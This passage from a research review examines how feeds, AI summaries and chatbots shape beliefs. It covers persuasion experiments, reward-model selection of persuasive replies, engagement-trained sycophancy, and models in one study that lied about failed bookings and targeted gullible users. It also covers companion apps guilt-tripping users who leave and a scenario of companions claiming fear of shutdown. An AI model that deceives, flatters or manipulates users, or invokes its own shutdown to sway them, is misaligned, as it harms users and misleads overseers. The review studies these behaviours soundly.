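Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and that hiding them made no detectable difference to how much people used X. If so, platforms could remove much of this hostility with little loss of engagement. Milli and colleagues, however, found that an algorithm built to maximise engagement selects angrier political posts, which is hard to reconcile with this result. But an angry post need not be anti-democratic, and a larger experiment might have found that hiding the hostile posts reduced engagement slightly.

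### What short experiments miss

All these experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so they don't measure one of the main ways an algorithm could affect a society. Politicians, journalists and influencers notice which posts do well and write more like them, and these new posts also reach people with chronological feeds.

Milli and colleagues point out that their own study and the Meta experiments could miss part of an algorithm's effect, because ranking can also change what people post. Suppose 10% of political posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking. People learn that anger gets attention, and after a few years 30% of the posts they write are angry. The algorithm favours these posts, so they make up 35% of what its users see. An experiment that gave some users a chronological feed would then find a difference of 5 points, even though the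 algorithm had raised the share of angry posts its users see by 25 points.

Short experiments can also overestimate the long-run effect. A shift measured the day after a week of hostile posts may be gone a month later, and people may get used to angry posts and stop reacting to them. The long-run effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. A better experiment would change the feeds of whole towns or countries, so that authors and audiences adapted together. It would need a platform's cooperation, and it would still miss part of the effect because many authors write for a national or international audience.

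### Whether selective reporting is worse than fake news

Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a reason why selective reporting might be a bigger problem than false claims. He noted that recommendation algorithms control the news people receive and, to some extent, what they find when they look for answers. People who doubt a false claim can look it up, but those who have seen only half the relevant facts have no particular claim to doubt. If they search anyway, another algorithm chooses the results.

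The Meta studies support him less than they first seem to. Content from untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of participants' Facebook feeds, but only 13.5% of what they saw was political, and that is the fairer comparison. Even if everything from untrustworthy sources was political, other political posts were only about four times as common (10.9% against 2.6%). Untrustworthy posts would therefore do the same total harm if each misled people, on average, about four times as much as another political post, which is quite possible. False stories are also unevenly distributed. Of the widely posted political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals.

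The experiment that removed reshared posts is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view. It cut the share of political news in people's feeds by more than half and reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. People ended up knowing less about the news, presumably because the posts they no longer saw had mostly come from trustworthy sources. If false content were the main problem, they should have ended up better informed.

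The X experiment also suggests that an algorithm can change people's opinions just by selecting among posts that others wrote. X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did, and people's opinions shifted. However, Gauthier and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true, so false ones may have caused some of the shift.

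These results make it likely that selection alone affects what people know, and perhaps what they think. They don't show that selection does more damage than fake news. To test that, researchers could show one group only true but one-sided posts and another group a balanced selection with some false posts mixed in, then ask both groups the same factual questions. None of the Facebook or X experiments made this comparison.

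### Search results and AI-written answers

A search engine is also a feed, although the user starts it with a question. An AI-written answer filters more heavily than a list of links, because users can still scroll down to low-ranked pages, while a summary leaves out most of what its sources contain. An AI system summarising the railway debate could truthfully mention faster journeys and new jobs but omit the cost and the demolished houses. The system's operator could cause such an omission, or outsiders could plant web pages for the system to repeat.

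The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets about how they get news. Social media and video networks had become the most widely used source, at 54%, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' websites and apps at 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

AI chatbots are still a much smaller source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call them their main source. Use is highest among the youngest adults, at 17%. Press Gazette reports 14% for South Korea, 6% for the US and 4% for the UK. These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the AI summaries at the top of search results. Google turns its summaries off for some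 news searches, particularly those about breaking stories, but shows them for background questions about the same events.

The survey measured whether people trust chatbots' answers, which doesn't show whether the answers are accurate. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of everyone else. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. Fewer than half of users say they always or often click through to the original source, so users would miss many errors.

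*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes how misplaced trust could develop. An assistant answers everyday questions correctly, and its user can check the answers. The user comes to rely on it for questions they can't check, and eventually lets it summarise all their news. About a third of people who use chatbots for news already ask them how reliable a source is, so a biased chatbot could also influence which other sources they believe.

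To catch selective reporting in a summary, an evaluator would need to list, before reading it, the facts that a well-informed reader would consider essential, and then count how many the summary leaves out. A summary of the railway that contained no false sentences but omitted the cost would pass a sentence-by-sentence check and fail this one.

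## Chatbots as persuaders: what the experiments show

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among things other people have written, a chatbot writes its own messages and can answer the reader's objections. Until recently it was unclear whether this made AI more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference. The data are consistent with anything from a human advantage of 0.05 to an AI advantage of 0.09.

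That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but much of the evidence came from old models in an unfavourable format. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single message rather than talking to the AI. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and subject, and found that AI did better against humans in conversation than in single messages. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above the much more capable GPT-4, so twelve comparisons were probably too few to separate these effects reliably. In newer experiments with better models and real conversations, AI has been clearly more persuasive than humans.

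### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British participants discussed 707 political positions with 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants earned a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved agreement by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller and could have missed one.

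The researchers then tested ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model with ten times more computing power (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Replace the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Add a reward model to freely available models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
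| Add a reward model to AI companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Give the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The second, third and fourth rows concern post-training, the further training that gives a language model a chosen behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of their own. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the project, which produced no clear gain. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. When a person tells the chatbot, for example, that the new railway line will cost too much, the chatbot drafts at least twelve replies, and the person sees only the one that the reward model scores highest.

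Using a reward model to choose among a chatbot's drafts is an early test of Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI might learn from many conversations which arguments work. The method worked well on weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that it raised the persuasiveness of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, compared with 27% for the best prompt. AI companies' own models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar to give the reward model much choice.

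The researchers concluded that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. That is probably right in the long run, but their own small chatbot depended on a large model. They trained its reward model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, using tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured people's opinions before and after. Anyone copying the method would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and those conversations.

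It is also unclear which kind of training works best. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions rather than talking to a chatbot. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive, but a further stage that trained it to prefer winning arguments over losing ones added nothing. This is nearly the reverse of the British result. Texts by GPT-4 moved opinions no further than neutral texts did, so a capable model doesn't persuade people in every format.

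A model's size mattered less than many people had feared. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained identically, the bigger ones were reliably more persuasive, but they found no reliable relationship among the companies' models, which also differ in post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them exceeds the 3.2 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and a model's persuasiveness can evidently rise by a third between versions without any announcement.

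The researchers also gave the chatbots eight strategies from earlier work on persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two of the techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. These techniques may work better for humans, whose personal stories are more believable.

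Personal information made the chatbots reliably but only very slightly more persuasive, whether the researchers put it in the prompt or used it in training. This is consistent with most research on targeted messages. Because the sample was so large, the result is also good evidence that the benefit is small, not merely hard to detect.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies, since most voters already know whom they support. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people stated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Participants knew the chatbot would try to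 persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The conversations lasted about six minutes. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points towards him. Scientific American reports larger effects in Canada, where about 1,500 people took part, and in Poland, where about 2,100 did. Supporters of the opposing side in those countries moved by up to 10 points.

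About one person in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the US also told the researchers that their voting intention had changed, Rand said, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. They said this a few minutes after a conversation, so the number of changed votes would be smaller.

The differences between countries may reflect how much voters had left to learn. Most Americans had heard about Trump for years. In another of the team's experiments, chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject few people had thought much about, and the shifts reached double digits (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). If this explanation is right, chatbots will have the most influence on new or obscure questions, which for many voters include AI policy.

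Lin's team compared its results with advertising effects from other experiments, which had different participants and questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertising more directly. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a placebo group saw something unrelated to politics.

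The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts in agreement above. A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank. The researchers instead used an estimate from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. By that estimate, a video against the increase moved 5.9% of people, compared with 13.6% for chatbots.

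So a conversation persuades more people than an ad does, at least among those who sit through both. It also takes longer, with the chatbot typically writing 614 words over seven exchanges, and the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a video of the same length would have been.

Chen and colleagues also compared models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was generally the least. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the average gains were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Even Grok 4's gain would be useful to a campaign. The models almost never refused to argue for the position the researchers chose. The only refusal in the second experiment came from Claude, which set out both sides instead.

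### Contests with skilled humans

People can be more persuasive than an ad, so Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had experience and a reason to try hard. Their four experiments, which ended in May 2026, comprised 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a human. The first three experiments concerned ten British policies. The table gives each group's persuasive effect and how far AI exceeded it, in percentage points.

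| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants; about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
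| 56 elite debaters | Nearly nine years of competition on average; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance. The best persuader in each of the skilled groups won £1,000, and the debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the policies themselves. AI was still more persuasive on every policy. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

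No individual human beat the AI average either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Skill varied surprisingly little within each group, with a typical spread of about 0.7 points, so recruiting more champions would be unlikely to turn up one who could beat the AI.

People can change their opinions about policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations instead. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person and Claude by 21.3p.

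This is a big difference, but canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking, not typing. The researchers had also told Claude to concentrate on what a donation would achieve, because an earlier study had found that this works. The result does show that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but it is weaker evidence about large or regular donations.

### Why AI won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some people to an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's. That matched the effect of debaters who had returned after coaching, and any true difference between the two is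 probably smaller than 2 points.

Participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, so its restrictions must have caused the fall. Much of AI's lead therefore came from writing more and faster. A skilled human might do as well as AI where messages have to be short and people expect to wait for them, as in many exchanges on social media, although AI could hold thousands of these exchanges at once.

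The experiment does not show why long, fast messages persuade people. The researchers think the reason is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no clear remaining advantage for AI over humans.

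This part of the evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The restrictions changed much more than the number of claims. People felt less understood by the restricted AI and enjoyed the conversation less, although the largest drops were in their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Long messages that arrive immediately may also give readers less opportunity to think of objections.

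Over a conversation of about 6.5 exchanges, the unrestricted AI wrote an estimated 1,900 words and the restricted one about 350. The restricted AI made more claims per hundred words (about 3.4 compared with 1.9) but was less persuasive. So if claims explain the difference in persuasion, it is because of their total number rather than their density. The total could matter because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last would be closer to manipulation than the other two, since the reader would be responding to the list's length rather than its content.

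The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some support. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to use facts, and it increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. Across the different strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But the instruction also changes a chatbot's tone and structure, so this is only an indirect test of whether the claims themselves persuade people.

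The best evidence against the explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave the same kind of instruction to newer models. It helped Claude and Grok slightly, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. How much a chatbot relied on sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. The best predictor of that change was whether the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition. This is also only a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, with chatbots more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

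Lin and colleagues took a different approach and forbade some chatbots to use facts. Chen and colleagues object that this may make a model worse in other ways. A cleaner experiment would give people messages of the same length, delivered at the same speed, with 5, 15 or 30 claims. Until somebody runs it, claim density is the most plausible explanation for why AI is more persuasive than humans, but it doesn't reliably predict what will make a particular model more persuasive.

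Deference to AI probably doesn't explain why chatbots persuade people. Participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know what they were talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, a chatbot that argued against unfounded beliefs was about equally effective whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or as a human expert.

### Persuasion and accuracy

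If chatbots persuade people with facts, it matters a great deal whether the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments most of them were. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that it largely agreed with professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

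- With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- The March 2025 version, which was more persuasive than the August 2024 one, had an accuracy rate about 12.5 points lower.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the freely available models by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive.

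The first of these is harder to interpret because the instruction also raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. People therefore received at least twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they remembered, and the researchers didn't measure that.

They also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the best model, prompt, post-training and personal information. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

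The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. More likely, a model made to produce many facts runs out of those it has learned and starts getting them wrong. In that case, a model that had learned more could be both persuasive and accurate. However, GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

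In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were told to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots were drawing on imbalances in what they had learned.

People are not good at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the other person thought it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated as strongly as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are also correlations, but they all suggest that being wrong does a persuader little harm.

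The audiences in these experiments apparently didn't reward accuracy. This may be the experiments' most worrying result for how societies form beliefs, because competition among persuaders would improve public debate if audiences did reward it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and use the systems. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A society that replaced misleading leaflets with the more accurate models could end up knowing more.

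### How long the effects last

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the first of the 2025 experiments. In the US election experiment, about a third remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer to follow up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving AI 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up, though the decline is too large for that to matter much.

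Most of the loss probably happens early. If about 39% of an effect survived the first month and it kept shrinking at that rate, less than 1% would be left after five months. But 14% was left, in most cases after ten months. These figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with people soon forgetting most of what a chatbot told them, but a few changing their minds for good.

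In the charity experiment, however, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

The remaining shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation. It is also larger than the average ad's immediate effect on voters in the archive of campaign tests, which was 1.2 points, although support for a policy is easier to move than a vote. The shift's persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few would keep that up for most of a year.

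Timing would be crucial for anyone using chatbots to persuade, since a conversation in the week before an election might have as much effect on the vote as several the previous winter. The alternative is to talk to people repeatedly, which a campaign can rarely afford with human staff. None of these experiments shows whether a tenth conversation adds as much as the first, or whether people get tired of the conversations. If the effects do add up, the figures for a single conversation understate what AI could do; otherwise, 1.9 points may be near the limit of the lasting effect.

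### Who took part, and how

The participants were volunteers who had signed up for paid online studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, grouped by traits such as age and politics, but no subgroup included people who would never agree to such a conversation. The policy conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the experiments don't show how often people would discuss politics with a stranger for that long without being paid.

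Every human persuader was also a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. People often take advice from a friend, a doctor or a colleague because they know that person, so AI's lead over strangers doesn't imply a lead over people they know. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers.

The chat software may also have held back the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. The ban on pasting was reasonable, because otherwise some would have pasted in arguments written by AI. But a real campaigner would have prepared paragraphs ready to send, and if AI's lead comes from the amount of text it can produce, those paragraphs might narrow it.

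Almost all the evidence comes from text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI also persuaded people in spoken conversation, but that version had only 24 participants, let them read a transcript during the conversation, and had no human persuader for comparison. Speech would remove some of AI's advantage, because people can't listen to 294 words in a second. Speech might also help human persuaders through warmth or physical presence, although earlier research found that video messages are only slightly more persuasive than written ones.

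The persuader in these conversations had no opponent. In an election or a public debate, someone else would argue the opposite case, possibly with the same AI. The effects of two equally persuasive chatbots might roughly cancel out, and a person who heard both might learn something from the argument. The measured effects therefore apply most directly where only one side has a good chatbot, or where people talk to only one side's chatbot.

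## Chatbots built to keep people talking

In the experiments above, researchers told each chatbot which position to argue for. Kokotajlo also worried about a slower route, in which a company optimises a chatbot to keep people talking, users grow attached to it, and its owner then uses that attachment to change what they believe. There is good evidence that companies have optimised chatbots in this way, although the average effects on users are modest. There is much less evidence that owners have used the attachment to change users' beliefs.

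### How ratings reward flattery

The app Chai lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developers made these characters more engaging. In one version of the method, they labelled a reply in past conversations as good if the user wrote back. They trained a reward model to predict that label and used it to choose among the chatbot's draft replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later did to make chatbots more persuasive. In live tests, the approach made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%.

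The two methods are so similar that a company already optimising for engagement would need little new engineering to optimise for persuasion, though it would need data on what its users believe.

Chai's label can reward flattery even though it doesn't measure it directly. Suppose a user describes an angry message they sent to their sister. One draft reply says the sister deserved it, and another suggests apologising. If 90% of users write back after the first and 80% after the second, the chatbot will start taking the user's side more often. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can arise this way without anyone intending it.

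Training a chatbot on users' ratings can also make it sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in an A/B test liked it. A flattering model does well in a test of whether people like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

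Training on ratings could have worse effects than this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested small language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, a model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about politics, a model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme users. In simulated therapy sessions, the researchers had only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug abuse. The model learned to identify those users and encourage their habits, while giving the rest sensible advice.

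Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead.

These results come from simulations in which another language model played the users, and the trained model usually saw a description hinting at who was gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the model still targeted gullible users when they removed the hint. Such users are probably harder to identify among real people. Still, a model that misbehaved with one user in fifty could go undetected for much longer than OpenAI's, which the company caught quickly because the flattery was so noticeable.

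### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times in each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

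The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, and users may like clingy ones. Chai's low rate suggests that optimising for engagement doesn't always lead to manipulative replies to goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023.

Companion chatbots can keep people talking after they say goodbye, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people who got an ordinary farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds, while those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to go.

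In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company might therefore be more likely to adopt them if it tracks minutes per session than if it tracks how many subscribers remain after a year.

### Advice that takes the user's side

General-purpose chatbots flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Some of these disagreements with Reddit may be reasonable, but probably not all of them.

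In the most realistic of several experiments on flattering chatbots, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who got a version that didn't flatter them, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, people's judgements were the same whether they were told a flattering reply came from an AI or a person, so labelling chatbots is unlikely to solve the problem.

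An exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests that the flattery works by leaving out the other side of an argument. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

### What happens over weeks

The best long-term evidence comes from randomised trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

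In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person falls into that group.

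The warm versions did not improve participants' mental health or social lives, nor did they detectably harm them. Moderate warmth created the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off. On a scale from 0 (the model's ordinary manner) to 1 (the warmest version), attachment peaked at about 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so companies could increase attachment by making their chatbots somewhat warmer.

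*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for a control group, which had none. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers chose dilemmas in which flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effects of ordinary use may be smaller.

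Other evidence suggests that the attachment is often weak. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the study ended. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back about a year later from 439, about a quarter of whom had stopped using chatbots altogether. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study wasn't an experiment, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion.

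### Barnes's companion and assistant

In 2021 the AI researcher Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion*, the essay that drew on Carl Shulman's ideas. She argued that the main limit on persuasion is personal time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than political campaigns do, but no campaign can supply every voter with a friend. She described two kinds of chatbot that might remove this limit:

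- A companion bot has a personality tailored to one user. After some months, about half of users have formed an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and somebody else fully controls the opinions it expresses.
- An assistant bot is reliable on everyday matters that its user can check. About half of users therefore trust it over their friends on matters they can't check, let it filter most of their information, and find it hard to switch to another product.

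Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to "highly competent persuasion", in which people who know that an AI may be lying to them talk to it for as long as they like, and about half of them then trust it more than any other source for at least a few days. She called these figures "very made-up numbers".

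| Part of the definition | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companion: half of users form a bond | Some users do; Kirk and colleagues' 23% is the nearest estimate, from one month of use |
| Companion: somebody else controls its opinions | Exists; written instructions are enough |
| Companion: influences opinions as much as a partner | Not demonstrated |
| Assistant: users trust it over their friends | Partly; Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were nearly as inclined to consult a flattering chatbot |
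| Assistant: filters most of what users read | Rare for news; 1% of people call chatbots their main source |

Kokotajlo's second step depends most on the third row. In the most relevant experiment, an eight-week one by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot's covert arguments had little effect. But that chatbot was an ordinary assistant, and people might listen more to a companion they had grown fond of. A good test would give some people a warm companion and others a cold one, have both companions mildly favour the same side of an obscure policy question, and compare the two groups' opinions after several months. None of the long-term trials above did this.

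However, Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner can change a user's belief even when nobody has asked the chatbot to change it. After a month, users of the warm versions agreed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, than users of the cold versions did. A single session had no detectable effect. The warm chatbots had talked about their own feelings and experiences, so their users had in effect heard a month of testimony on the subject. The result doesn't imply that warmth would change views on unrelated subjects, such as taxes.

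In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies facing regulation use their AI companions to win public sympathy. Each companion tells its user that it is afraid of being modified or shut down, and the companies might profit if users believe it.

### Owners and governments that steer answers

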